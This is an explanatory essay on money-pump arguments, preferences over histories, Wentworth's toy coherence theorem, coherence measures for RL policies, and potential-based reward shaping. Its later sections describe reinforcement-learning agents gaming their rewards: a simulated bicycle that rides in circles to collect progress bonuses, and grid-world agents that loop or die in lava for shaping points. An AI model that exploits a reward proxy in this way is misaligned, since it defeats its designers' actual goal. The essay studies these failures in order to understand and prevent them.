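Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Maurice had paid for an evening at home without cowardice, and the trader took it away just by making another offer. Filipović answers that the trader has no secret information and only makes offers that Maurice is free to refuse, and that transitive preferences were supposed to prevent exactly this kind of exploitation.

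They can both be right. The loss doesn't show that Maurice is irrational, especially since he would have kept his ticket to Rome if he had seen the third offer coming. But if transitive preferences over finely divided outcomes don't protect him from being pumped, then we can't use that danger as the reason for having them.

### San Francisco after a full circuit

The taxi passenger's case is easier to judge than Maurice's. Suppose she splits San Francisco into A before the trip and A′ after it, as the first traveller could. If her preferences are then transitive, her three rides commit her to preferring A′ with $150 spent to A with nothing spent, which means she would rather pay $150 to go all the way round than never leave.

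Nobody could offer Maurice the comparisons that his split depended on, but before the passenger sets off, a driver can ask her whether she would like the whole circuit for $150 or would rather stay where she is. Where she has been, unlike what she has turned down, doesn't depend on what was on offer. Even Filipović's coarse outcomes can include some history. In one of Dreier's examples, $100 that a person stole is different from $100 that she received as a gift, whatever else she could have had.

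If she turns down the circuit but then buys the same three rides one at a time, "I wanted to go round" is a poor excuse. She could say that a circuit bought in three purchases differs from a circuit bought in one, but then her reasoning starts to resemble Herb's.

Extending each view to the passenger who likes the ride and the one who gives no reason leads to these verdicts:

| View | Likes the ride | Gives no reason |
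|---|---|---|
| Broome | A′ may count as different, because the ride made the trip better | A′ and A are the same, or she must be indifferent between them, so paying is irrational |
| Dreier | A′ is different, because she cares about having gone round | Irrational if she doesn't care about having gone round, but not if she does |
| Sobel | She values the circuit more than staying, so there is no cycle | Her choices may form a cycle, but what she values can't, so we need to find out what that is |
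| Mamou | A complete description includes the ride | Irrational if cities and money are all she cares about |
| Filipović | A′ can be different, because the route is part of its history | She has a cycle, and no competing considerations to excuse it |

The views agree about the first passenger, though for Broome it matters that enjoyment is good and not only that she wants it. They disagree about the second because she gives no reason, which leaves two possibilities. She may not care whether she has gone round, in which case she has spent $150 on nothing by her own standards. Or she may want to have gone round but be unable to say why.

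Wanting this isn't so unusual. Many walkers would rather finish a circular path than turn back just before the end, even if the last stretch is dull. Broome has to find something good about completing a circle or tell these walkers that they should be indifferent. Dreier doesn't have to criticize them, but then he can't criticize anyone who sincerely reports a preference like Herb's either. Dreier's question is more useful for deciding whether a loop is a mistake by the agent's own standards, because with Broome's we could fault a passenger who got exactly what she wanted.

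## Tickets for coloured shirts: exploiting an agent that cares about histories

A passenger who wants to go round in a circle can defend spending $150 on it, because she has no preference cycle among cities. But she could still have a preference cycle among journeys. A trader could then exploit her just as the dean exploited the academic, simply by selling something different.

In a reply to *a confusion about preference orderings*, the commenter fbacus gives an example with shirts. A man likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays. Every Saturday he pays $1 to swap his red shirt for a green one, and every Monday he pays $1 to swap back. After a year he has spent $104 and is wearing the red shirt he started in.

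Like the commuter, he just wants different things on different days, so nobody is money-pumping him. He can still overspend, though. A green weekend costs him $2, including the change back, so if it is worth only $1.50 to him, he should stay in red all week, even if each swap seems worth its price on the day. If he swapped anyway, the mistake would come from short-sightedness, not from a preference cycle.

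### Three tickets for one Monday

Now suppose that on weekdays the man still prefers red to green, but also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow. He holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and a trader offers him other tickets for the same day.

| Swap | Charge | Ticket for Monday | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any swap | – | Red | $0 |
| Yellow for red | Free | Yellow | $0 |
| Green for yellow | Free | Green | $0 |
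| Red for green | $1 | Red | $1 |

He will wear red on Monday, as he would have done anyway, and he is a dollar poorer. He can't explain the swaps by saying his tastes vary with the day, because all three tickets are for the same day. He also never got to wear the yellow or green shirt.

The man's preferences are about histories, since he cares what he wears each day and not just how things stand at the end. Each ticket represents the large set of histories in which he wears the ticket's colour next Monday. His preferences among these sets form a cycle, which is enough for the trader to exploit him.

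Foresight would protect him from these three offers, as it protected the academic. But, like the academic, he would pay $1 just to keep his red ticket if refusing to pay led to free offers of green and then yellow.

### Prepaid circuits

According to fbacus, we could also exploit someone who enjoys paying to go from A to B to C and back, by letting them choose what happens during some future period. Suppose a company sells vouchers for a trip round San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose next Saturday, by taxi, train or bus. A passenger who loves such trips compares them in three respects:

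- The bus has the best views, then the train, then the taxi.
- The train is the most comfortable, then the taxi, then the bus.
- The taxi is the fastest, then the bus, then the train.

Of any two circuits, she prefers the one that is better in two of these respects. So she prefers the train to the taxi, the bus to the train, and the taxi to the bus. She starts with a taxi voucher and pays $1 for each of three swaps, which bring her back to a taxi voucher. On Saturday she goes round by taxi and has a lovely time, but she could have done so without spending the $3. Her love of circuits explains why she wanted a voucher, but not why she paid to get back the one she had.

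The trader can't do this to a passenger who ranks the circuits consistently. Suppose the taxi circuit is worth $160 to her, the train $162 and the bus $165. She will pay up to $2 to move from taxi to train and up to $3 to move from train to bus. To go back to the taxi, she would want at least $5. If v is the value of a circuit in dollars, the most she would pay for all three swaps together is

[v(train) − v(taxi)] + [v(bus) − v(train)] + [v(taxi) − v(bus)] = 0.

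Each value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero whatever the values and however many vouchers there are. The formula assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her, but she would be safe from exploitation even without that assumption, like the short-sighted pizza customer with a consistent ranking.

### The condition behind both pumps

Both pumps work only if the trades themselves don't affect how the agent values the goods. Let (h, m, t) be the outcome in which the agent gets history h, has m dollars left, and has made the series of trades t. The agent must be indifferent between (h, m, t) and (h, m, t′) for any two series of trades t and t′. It can still care strongly about what happens in h, such as the colour of Monday's shirt or the route of Saturday's trip.

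If the condition fails, the man could prefer getting the red ticket back to never having given it up, in which case his dollar would have bought him something he values.

fbacus considers the condition fairly safe for human beings. For shirts this seems right, since few people getting dressed on a Monday care how often they exchanged the ticket. It is a bit less safe for the vouchers. Going from taxi to train to bus and back to taxi is itself a loop, and someone who loves every kind of loop might enjoy that one too, like the customer who enjoyed the waiter's trips.

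The condition can also fail if the trader seems so keen to get rid of red tickets that the man starts to suspect the red shirts shrink. The ticket is then worth less to him after the trades than before, even though he doesn't care about trading as such. This can't happen if he knows the whole series of offers from the start, as *Money-Pump Arguments* requires.

### Caring about every trade

The man can escape by caring about the trades. For example, he might feel foolish taking back a ticket he had given up, as the pizza customer might feel foolish taking back a slice. This adds only one fact to each outcome, whether he has given up that colour before, so he has to rank six goods instead of three.

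One extra fact may not be enough, because a trader who knows about it can look for a cycle among the six goods. The man may then need more distinctions to escape again, and the number of goods can grow quickly. If he cares about which ticket he held after each of ten offers, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible records.

A reply to the forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* considers the extreme case of this. If we apply the standard theory to an agent that makes a series of choices, each outcome is a complete description of everything in the future the agent could affect. The reply objects that nobody can know how their actions will affect all that, or even what actions they will be able to take later.

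These distinctions protect the agent partly by making some offers impossible. A trader can't offer "a red shirt on Monday, never having traded" to someone who has just traded. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that outcomes that include information about the rest of the decision tree can't occur in every tree, and it explicitly assumes that the pump is possible.

Grilo (2026) explains in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 derivation of expected-utility theory has a similar requirement. Hammond wants a choice's consequences to include anything that ought to affect it, such as regret and sunk costs. But his proofs also require the agent's decision rule to cover every logically possible finite tree with those consequences. The more of the agent's past we include in the consequences, the fewer such trees are available for the proofs.

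Avoiding exploitation therefore doesn't require a consistent ranking. *On money pumps* (2001), an article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, proves that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Further conditions are needed to derive choices that fit an ordering.

This freedom makes the man hard to predict. When he cared only about colours and money, we could work out his answer to any offer from a few comparisons. Now we also need his trading record, and if he has never had that record before, we may learn nothing from his past choices. He would have trouble even sending a friend to trade for him, since "get me yellow if you can" no longer describes what he wants.

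A simple dislike of going back on a trade does little harm in either respect. The man would become unpredictable only if he treated every trading record as a separate good, with no rule connecting them. He would then be much like the twitching robot, whose utility function only restates its behaviour.

### Whether anyone has preferences over histories

Nostalgebraist doesn't accept that preferences are really about complete histories. Outside science fiction, nobody chooses between two full descriptions of the rest of their life. Faced with such a choice, nostalgebraist would have no immediate preference and would have to work one out from the preferences people actually use, which are about the particular events in each life.

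Nostalgebraist also argues that this view would leave decision theory with very little content. A history could contain any sequence of events, and a person's ranking of histories could reflect wildly different tastes from one moment to the next, but the theory would represent histories only by labels such as A and B. Money-pump arguments, which philosophers take seriously, would then be a simple misunderstanding, because they involve several decisions by an agent whose tastes stay fixed.

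fbacus answers that the objects of preference can be coarse sets of histories, such as all those in which you wear red next Monday and have $1,000. You don't need an opinion about every detail. If you get $100 either way, you are presumably indifferent to how the universe was arranged five billion years ago, and this indifference is as easy to recognise as your preference for $100 over $10. Similarly, probability theory allows for propositions too specific for anyone to think about, and we leave them out when we use it.

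The ticket example answers the objection that nobody chooses between whole lives. The man with the tickets makes three ordinary choices, and each affects which set of histories he ends up in. The example also shows how a money pump can apply to preferences over histories, since his taste in Monday's shirts stays the same while he trades.

It doesn't fully answer the complaint that the theory is empty. Coarse sets are useful because they leave out details, which here include how the man got his ticket. Nostalgebraist is right that we can infer almost nothing about what is rational from histories alone. The pump argument depends on a further claim about which parts of a history the agent cares about. fbacus accepts this, but replies that realistic agents have preferences with the necessary structure, so a result that covers only such agents is still important.

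### Offers that tell the passengers apart

Someone buying benefits that an observer can't see may look exactly like a victim of a money pump, as a comment on the forum question *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* points out. The observer can tell them apart by how they respond to new offers, as with the four taxi passengers.

Two passengers ride from San Francisco to Berkeley to San Jose and back to San Francisco, paying $50 a ride. One has a preference cycle among the cities, never thinks beyond the next ride, and would pay up to $60 for each move. The other would pay $160 for a completed circuit and nothing for an unfinished one.

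When they reach San Jose, someone offers to put each of them in San Francisco instantly and for free. The passenger with cyclic preferences accepts, since she wanted only to be there. The lover of circuits pays $50 for the last ride instead, because skipping it would spoil the trip. The offer distinguishes them in San Jose but not in Berkeley, where both would refuse a free jump to San Francisco. The lover of circuits would refuse because it would cut out San Jose, and the other passenger because she likes Berkeley better.

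Changing the fares also separates them:

| Fares for the three rides | Total | Has a cycle among cities | Wants a completed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, $50, $50 | $150 | Goes round | Goes round |
| $55, $55, $55 | $165 | Goes round | Stays at home |
| $20, $20, $110 | $150 | Stops in San Jose | Goes round |

The passenger with cyclic preferences considers the price of each ride, while the lover of circuits considers the price of the whole lap. An observer who doesn't know how much either would pay can find out which price matters by raising the fares and moving them from one ride to another. This test wouldn't work so well on someone who enjoys each ride separately, because she too would judge the rides one by one. She would still turn down the free jump, though.

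The company could also sell vouchers for a whole lap at $150 each. The passenger with cyclic preferences refuses, because the voucher would only return her to San Francisco with less money. The passenger who likes travelling in circuits buys one. The company can then offer to swap her voucher for other kinds of circuit, at a dollar per swap, to see whether she ever ends up with the voucher she started with.

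If she does, she may say that she enjoyed the swapping. The company can check this by offering her all three swaps as a package for $3, just as a driver could check whether a passenger really wanted to go round.

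## Three rooms and a deadline: a proof for utility over the final state

The company could only find out what its passengers wanted by making them offers. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) shows that some behaviour is inconsistent for an agent that cares only about where it ends up, even if nobody offers it anything.

Wentworth's agent always knows its current state, and that state and its action together determine the next state. It acts for a fixed number of steps, until a deadline T. Its policy can depend on the time and the current state, but it has no memory beyond what the state records. Its utility depends only on the state at the deadline.

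### Working back from the deadline

Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move from A to B, B to C, or C to A. It gets 1 point for being in A at the deadline, 4 for B and 3 for C.

Being in a room before the deadline earns nothing, but some rooms are better to be in than others because of where the agent can get to from them. If u is the final-state utility, the value V of being in state S at time t is

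V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach in one step,

with V(S, T) = u(S). This is backward induction with numbers. For the three rooms it gives these values:

| Room | At the deadline | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With one step left, A is worth 4 because the agent can still move to B. C is worth only 3 because the agent can't reach anything better from there in one step. With two steps left, the agent can get from C to B through A.

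A policy is optimal if every step takes the agent to a state with the highest value it can reach. An agent in B with three steps left could stay there, or it could go to C, then A, then back to B, arriving at the deadline. Both plans are equally good because they end in the best room and moving carries no penalty. With 300 steps left, the agent could go round a hundred times and do just as well.

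### An agent that always moves

Now suppose we don't know what the rooms are worth to the agent, but we know that it moves on at every step, whichever room it is in. For this policy to be optimal, its choices at the last step require the following:

- In A it moves to B when it could have stayed, so u(B) ≥ u(A).
- In B it moves to C when it could have stayed, so u(C) ≥ u(B).
- In C it moves to A when it could have stayed, so u(A) ≥ u(C).

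So the three utilities must be equal. The policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which room it ends up in, and for that agent every policy is optimal.

The argument depends on what the agent would do in all three rooms, which we can't learn by watching it once. If it starts in A with three steps left, it goes round and finishes in A, just as an agent that liked A best might. To get all three inequalities, we would have to start it in each room or know how it was built.

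Wentworth's own example is an agent that always stays put, in a world where it can reach every state from every other. If it stays in A when it could have gone to B or C, then A must be at least as good as either. But it would also stay in B or C, so each of those must be at least as good as the other two states. An agent that never moves can therefore be just as inconsistent as one that keeps moving.

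The general theorem says that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same utility, and it identifies which policies these are. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a policy is optimal for some final-state utility, and use the rule above to work out the value of every state at every earlier time.
2. Suppose there are two states from which the agent could go to either X or Y at the next step. From one it goes to X, and from the other it goes to Y. Then X must be worth at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as X, so V(X, t) = V(Y, t).
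3. The value of X is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from X. If the policy leads from X to the final state P, and from Y to Q, then u(P) = u(Q).
4. These equalities can form chains. If u(P) = u(Q) and u(Q) = u(R), then all three are equal. If the chains connect all the final states, they must all have the same utility.

For the converse, we group final states together whenever the policy's choices force them to have equal utility. Suppose there is more than one group. The policy may choose some groups over others, but these choices can't form a cycle, because a cycle would force the groups in it to have equal utility, and they would have been a single group. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best. The policy is optimal for the utility function given by these numbers, which isn't constant.

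The agent that always moves through the three rooms shows why the proof needs to cover circles. With one step left, it has a different pair of options in each room, so step 2 doesn't apply, but the agent's choices still form a circle. The inconsistency is easier to see with two steps left. The agent can then end up in any of the three rooms wherever it starts, but it ends up in C if it starts in A, in A if it starts in B, and in B if it starts in C.

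### A charge for moving

If the agent really doesn't care where it ends up, moving all the time does it no harm. So suppose we deduct an amount c, greater than zero, from its final utility for every move. Any charges from before the last step come off both sides of each comparison, so for the policy to be optimal we need

u(B) − c ≥ u(A),

u(C) − c ≥ u(B),

u(A) − c ≥ u(C).

If we add these together, the utilities cancel and leave −3c ≥ 0, which is impossible, so no values for the rooms can make this policy optimal. Equal values no longer help, because an agent indifferent between the rooms would stay where it was and avoid the charge.

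Real agents are rarely optimal, but Wentworth points out that the theorem also holds approximately. Suppose the agent's choice at the last step can fall short of the best one by up to ε. If moving is free, the values that an always-moving agent gives the rooms can differ by at most 2ε. If moving costs c, adding the inequalities shows that ε must be at least c. So carelessness about cents could explain why an agent goes round at a cent a move, but to go round at $50 a move it would have to be careless about $50.

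Wentworth uses the theorem to answer people who say that nobody will try to money-pump them. It involves no trades or adversaries, only an agent choosing where to go. One commenter objected that the theorem can leave these out only because it assumes that the agent is maximising a utility over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually start with preferences and try to derive the utility. The description is fair, since the theorem provides a test of whether behaviour fits a final-state utility and doesn't show that an agent must have one. After Wentworth explained the theorem's purpose, the commenter said they had misunderstood its scope.

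### Payoffs before the deadline

If we can also assign rewards to individual steps, any policy can be optimal. We can reward the action the policy chooses at each step by enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Shah's utility function similarly rewards an agent for following its own policy.

In the three rooms, these payoffs have to be for moving. If they were for being in a particular room at a particular time, the inequalities for the last step would also hold at every earlier step, so the agent would have to be indifferent between the rooms throughout.

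Wentworth concludes that coherence matters mainly for long-range goals. We can still describe an incoherent agent as maximising something, but mostly things that are close to it in time. He compares this to electric fields. We can produce any field if we can put charges anywhere, but only certain fields are possible in the empty space away from the charges. Similarly, the theorem restricts behaviour only when the agent is far from the things it cares about.

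A commenter asked about an agent that cares about the state at one intermediate time as well as at the end. Wentworth replied that the theorem could be extended to cases like this, but that it would imply little without long stretches between payoffs.

Another commenter asked why we should expect a superintelligent AI system to be the kind of agent the theorem applies to. Wentworth replied that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it were maximising a utility over distant things. The commenter wasn't convinced, because an agent can care about the distant future without trying to maximise any particular thing, and can care about histories as well. The objection seems right to me. The theorem applies to agents that care only about a distant state, and most people who make long-term plans also care about how they carry them out.

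### An agent that wants less money

We derived the contradiction by deducting the charge c from the agent's utility. If we instead make money part of the state, as in the corkscrew example, the agent can't return to any state it has paid to leave. Each move in that example costs a dollar, so the agent goes from (A, $10) to (B, $9) and so on.

We can now find a final-state utility for which always moving is optimal, as long as the money lasts. For example, we could subtract a point for every dollar the agent has left. The agent should then pay to move at every step, because that gets rid of its money fastest.

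Few agents want this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. To call the paid loop irrational, we also have to assume that the agent prefers more money to less, as the shirt-ticket example in the comments on *a confusion about preference orderings* does. That assumption comes from what we know about the agent, not from the mathematics.

Even without this premise, we can use the theorem to criticize some agents that spend money. Suppose an agent always pays a dollar to move when it has two steps left, and always stays put at the last step. From (A, $10) it goes to (B, $9) and stays there, when it could have ended in (A, $10) by staying put twice. So u(B, $9) ≥ u(A, $10). But with one step left in (A, $10), it would refuse to pay a dollar to go to B, so u(A, $10) ≥ u(B, $9). The same argument applies to every later pair of states, so all these states must have the same utility. Wanting to be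 poor doesn't explain this agent's behaviour, because an agent that wanted to be poor would also pay at the last step.

### Two doors and two prizes

We could compare the agent's two decisions in that example because they were about the same final state. The agent can reach (B, $9) by moving and then staying, or by staying and then moving. If no two routes could lead to the same state, we couldn't make this kind of comparison.

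A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* pointed out an exception to the theorem, and Wentworth's reply began "Technically correct." The exception is an agent that always starts in the same place and whose options branch like a tree, so that only one route leads to each state. Whatever the agent does, we can give 1 point to the state where it ends up and 0 to every other. Its route is then optimal, because no other route reaches that state. If we instead subtract a point from each final state for every departure from the agent's policy on the way there, the utility also fits what the agent would have done on every other branch.

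The routes must never meet, and the agent must never be able to return to a state. The second condition isn't enough on its own, since it already held for every state the agent paid to leave.

Another commenter gave an example with two prize rooms. An agent can come in by the front door or the side door, and from either it can reach Prize Room A or Prize Room B. If only the final room matters, it can't be optimal to choose A from the front door and B from the side door unless the rooms are equally good. But suppose the state also records how the agent got there, and it gets 3 extra points for going straight. From the front door, straight ahead is Room A, and from the side door it is Room B. If the prize in Room A is worth 5 points and the one in Room B is worth 4, the totals are:

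| Entrance | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |
| Side door | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The agent should now choose A from the front door and B from the side door. Room A reached from the front is a different state from Room A reached from the side, just as Maurice's two ways of staying at home were different outcomes. If every state includes its full history, no two routes lead to the same state, so every policy is consistent with some utility function over final states.

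Almost everything in the real world leaves a trace, so this exception raises doubts about whether the theorem is useful there. According to the commenter who raised it, the laws of physics preserve enough information that even a preference for never using your little finger could in principle be rewritten as a preference about the future, though an absurdly complicated one about the speeds of individual air molecules on 1 January 2050. The commenter regards this as an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, there are many ways to reach the same result.

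The same comment imagines someone who cares only about what a ledger of past events will contain in 2050. They could do whatever they liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger to change it. If nobody could alter the ledger, the commenter would say that this person really has preferences over histories, and that the ledger is just a way of implementing them.

Wentworth adds that the theorem assumes the agent can see the entire state, but no real agent can see the position of every molecule. The proof no longer works if the agent isn't sure which state it is in. Such an agent might, for example, have a good reason to visit a room and come back, like the scout who paid to look at a bad place.

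### Measuring coherence in small worlds

The theorem is only about whether a policy fits some final-state utility that isn't the same for every state. A few months earlier, in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) had tried to measure how coherent a policy is. They used the ratio that Xu and Rivera later called goal-directedness, which compares how likely a policy is to come from a random reward function with how likely it is to be picked at random. Unlike the theorem, this measure allows payoffs at every step.

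This ratio is hard to calculate directly, because very few reward functions make any particular policy optimal. They estimated it by imagining a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, we pick a random reward function and find an optimal policy for it. If it lands tails, we pick a random policy. A classifier then looks at the policy, but not at any rewards, and estimates the probability p that the coin landed heads. By Bayes' theorem,

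p = P(π | random reward function) / [P(π | random reward function) + P(π | random policy)],

and therefore

coherence of π = p / (1 − p).

A policy that is equally likely to have come from either source has a coherence of 1. If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward function, that policy's coherence is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The best clues in the 10,000 small worlds described earlier were staying put and keeping states within reach, followed by how long a policy took to enter a loop. Combining the clues improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did little better than a simple statistical model.

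Every policy in these worlds ends in a loop, even if the agent only stands still, because there are only ten states and the agent always does the same thing in the same state. Xu, Ngo and Soto expected a good policy to travel to a rewarding part of the world and then go round it indefinitely, and they thought a longer loop could take in more rewards. Going round in circles is therefore not a sign of incoherence by this measure.

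The measure worked less well in other tests. The classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish policies optimal for sparse rewards from policies optimal for rewards on every move. In less structured worlds, where each action led to random states with random probabilities, 10,000 reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one turned up no more than three times. Optimal policies were hard to tell from random ones there.

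A commenter on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* proposed a test closer to Wentworth's theorem, checking whether any value function without payoffs at each step fits the policy. Someone replied that some value function always fits. The commenter answered that this is true only if payoffs are allowed at every step, and gave a two-state example. Without them, an agent that goes from A to B when it could stay in A, and from B to A when it could stay in B, would have to value each state more than the other.

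The reply suggested a version that allows for degrees of coherence. We could look at a part of the world without rewards and check whether the agent always takes the shortest route to whichever exit it uses, and whether its choices are consistent with a ranking of the exits. A policy with a few contradictions would then count as more coherent than one with many.

A follow-up post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), tested the classifiers on deliberately damaged policies for Taxi, a simple computer game in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. The researchers took policies that played well and changed about 70 or 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy no longer fitted any value function of the kind the commenter had described. They reported that the classifiers' ratings matched their intuitions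 about which policies were coherent.

Six months later, Xu and Rivera reported that this test had failed. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as highly as the originals. In another test, they swapped the game's six actions in pairs. Actions that moved the taxi now moved it in a different direction, and actions that normally left it in place still did. The ratings didn't change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were detecting something more like how often the taxi stayed put than incoherence in Wentworth's sense. A taxi stuck in a loop of several streets is always moving, so a classifier that relied on this clue wouldn't flag it.

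They also questioned whether Wentworth's criterion was the right one for their purposes. If there were no payoffs along the way, the value of an action should be close to the value of the best action at the next step. The average difference between these values grew as they trained a taxi to play the game normally. This isn't very surprising, because the game does have payoffs along the way. The taxi gets 20 points for delivering its passenger, loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place, and loses 1 for any other step. A taxi stuck in a loop therefore keeps losing points, but the classifiers weren't given the score.

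## A bicycle that rode in circles: rewards added up along the way

In the Taxi game, a taxi that gets stuck in a loop loses points, but a reward can also encourage looping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

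Suppose the cyclist earns one point for every metre closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the nearest point to the goal is 40 metres closer than the farthest one, so the cyclist earns 40 points on the inward half of each lap and loses none on the way back out. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Circling earns the same after 25 laps, and each further lap adds another 40 points.

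The cyclist did well by the score it was trained on and failed only by the standard of Randløv and Alstrøm, who wanted it to reach its destination. It is like the customer who enjoys the waiter's trips, except that nobody meant to give the cyclist a preference for riding in circles.

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that the reward function rewarded the circling, which is a weaker claim than saying that circling was the best the cyclist could do. An example in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), helps show the difference. A cyclist can move back and forth along a line of four places, with the goal just beyond the last one. The cyclist loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal except the one that reaches it. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step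 back loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point.

Without discounting, there is no best plan. However many times the cyclist goes back and forth before finishing, one more round trip would have added a point. With discounting, the answer depends on the discount factor γ. A cyclist next to the goal can take the 100 points or step back and forth forever, which is worth

(−1 + 2γ) / (1 − γ²).

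This is about 49 if γ is 0.99 and about 499 if γ is 0.999. So the same profitable loop is a mistake for a fairly impatient cyclist but the best plan for a patient one.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Researchers call extra rewards that guide a learner *reward shaping*. The obvious repair is to charge the cyclist for moving away as much as it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a general form of this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

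F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in potential. Around a loop from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back to s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0.

The potentials cancel around a loop of any length, as the voucher values did for the passenger who ranked her circuits consistently. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops the physics analogy suggested by the word "potential" and treats these rewards as the gradient of a potential. Height behaves the same way, since a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended, whatever her route.

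Klassen gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as before anyone added a bonus.

Ng and colleagues proved two things about adding rewards to a task:

- If the added reward has the potential-based form, the best policies for the new reward are exactly the best policies for the original one.
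- If it doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which it leads the agent to a policy that wasn't optimal before.

The first part follows from the same cancellation. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started and so can't favour one policy over another. In tasks that end, designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, the agent would get different extra rewards for endings with different potentials. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

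The second part, shown by Ng and colleagues, means that a designer who knows nothing else about the task can't rely on a bonus that isn't potential-based to leave the best policy unchanged. Such a bonus can still leave it unchanged in some environments. For example, Klassen's original bonus isn't potential-based, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the cyclist next to the goal should still finish.

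### A loop can still earn something

With discounting, the extra rewards around a loop don't add up to exactly zero. Suppose a cyclist passes three markers that are 60, 50 and 40 metres from the goal, then returns to the first. Let the potential be minus the distance, and let the discount factor γ be 0.99.

| Move | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m to 50 m | 0.99 × (−50) + 60 = 10.5 | 10.50 |
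| 50 m to 40 m | 0.99 × (−40) + 50 = 10.4 | 10.30 |
| 40 m to 60 m | 0.99 × (−60) + 40 = −19.4 | −19.01 |
| Whole loop | | 1.78 |

Circling still earns a few points, as in the original mistake, but a cyclist who waits at the 60-metre marker earns just as many. Waiting earns 0.6 points per step, which comes to a discounted total of 1.78 after three steps. The extra rewards approach a total of 60 if the cyclist waits or circles forever, and they also total 60 if it rides to the goal, where the potential is zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can earn shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total return by looping for them.

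A learner may still get stuck. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus in small grid worlds. The agent had 324 steps to find a gap in a wall or in a line of lava and reach the goal in the far corner. It saw only the squares near it and had no memory. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with less for slower routes.

In one condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded progress towards the goal and ignored movement away from it, as Randløv and Alstrøm had. An agent going back and forth between two neighbouring squares needs six actions per round trip, because it has to turn around at each end. They calculated that repeating this forever could be worth about 2 points after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test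 runs contained loops. When the agents ran out of time in training, they had typically collected at least 11 points in bonuses, before discounting.

Agents that received a potential-based bonus calculated from the same straight-line distance did much better. They reached the goal in 97% of final tests with the wall and 61% with the lava. But agents without any bonus reached it in 100% and 76%, so removing the incentive to loop didn't make the bonus helpful. The straight-line bonus also more than doubled deaths early in training with the lava. Because final states had a potential of zero, stepping into lava halfway to the goal earned about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying gave no advantage over a whole episode, but agents early in training respond to the reward for each step.

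Some agents looped even without an incentive to loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles. With a smaller field of view, three of ten agents trained this way on the wall task got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected that a small reward for waiting far from the goal was the cause, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown. So a trained agent's looping doesn't show that its reward favoured looping.

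### Points for being somewhere

The cyclist got a bonus for moves. Rewards for being in a state work differently, because they don't cancel when the agent goes round in a circle. The first traveller earned more by going round than by staying at home, but even more by stopping in San Jose.

To prove the general result, suppose that the agent can stay in any state without penalty, that each move carries a penalty of at least c > 0, and that the discount factor γ is constant. Let r(s) be the reward for spending a step in state s, and let b be the state on the loop with the highest reward.

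1. Staying in b forever earns r(b) + γr(b) + γ²r(b) + …, which adds up to r(b) / (1 − γ).
2. An agent that circles from b pays for a move at every step and never reaches a state on the loop better than b. It therefore earns at most r(b) − c per step, or (r(b) − c) / (1 − γ) in total.
3. Staying is better by at least c / (1 − γ).

An agent that starts elsewhere on the loop should follow it as far as b and stop there. Circling forever is therefore never optimal. The proof holds whether or not some state off the loop is better than b.

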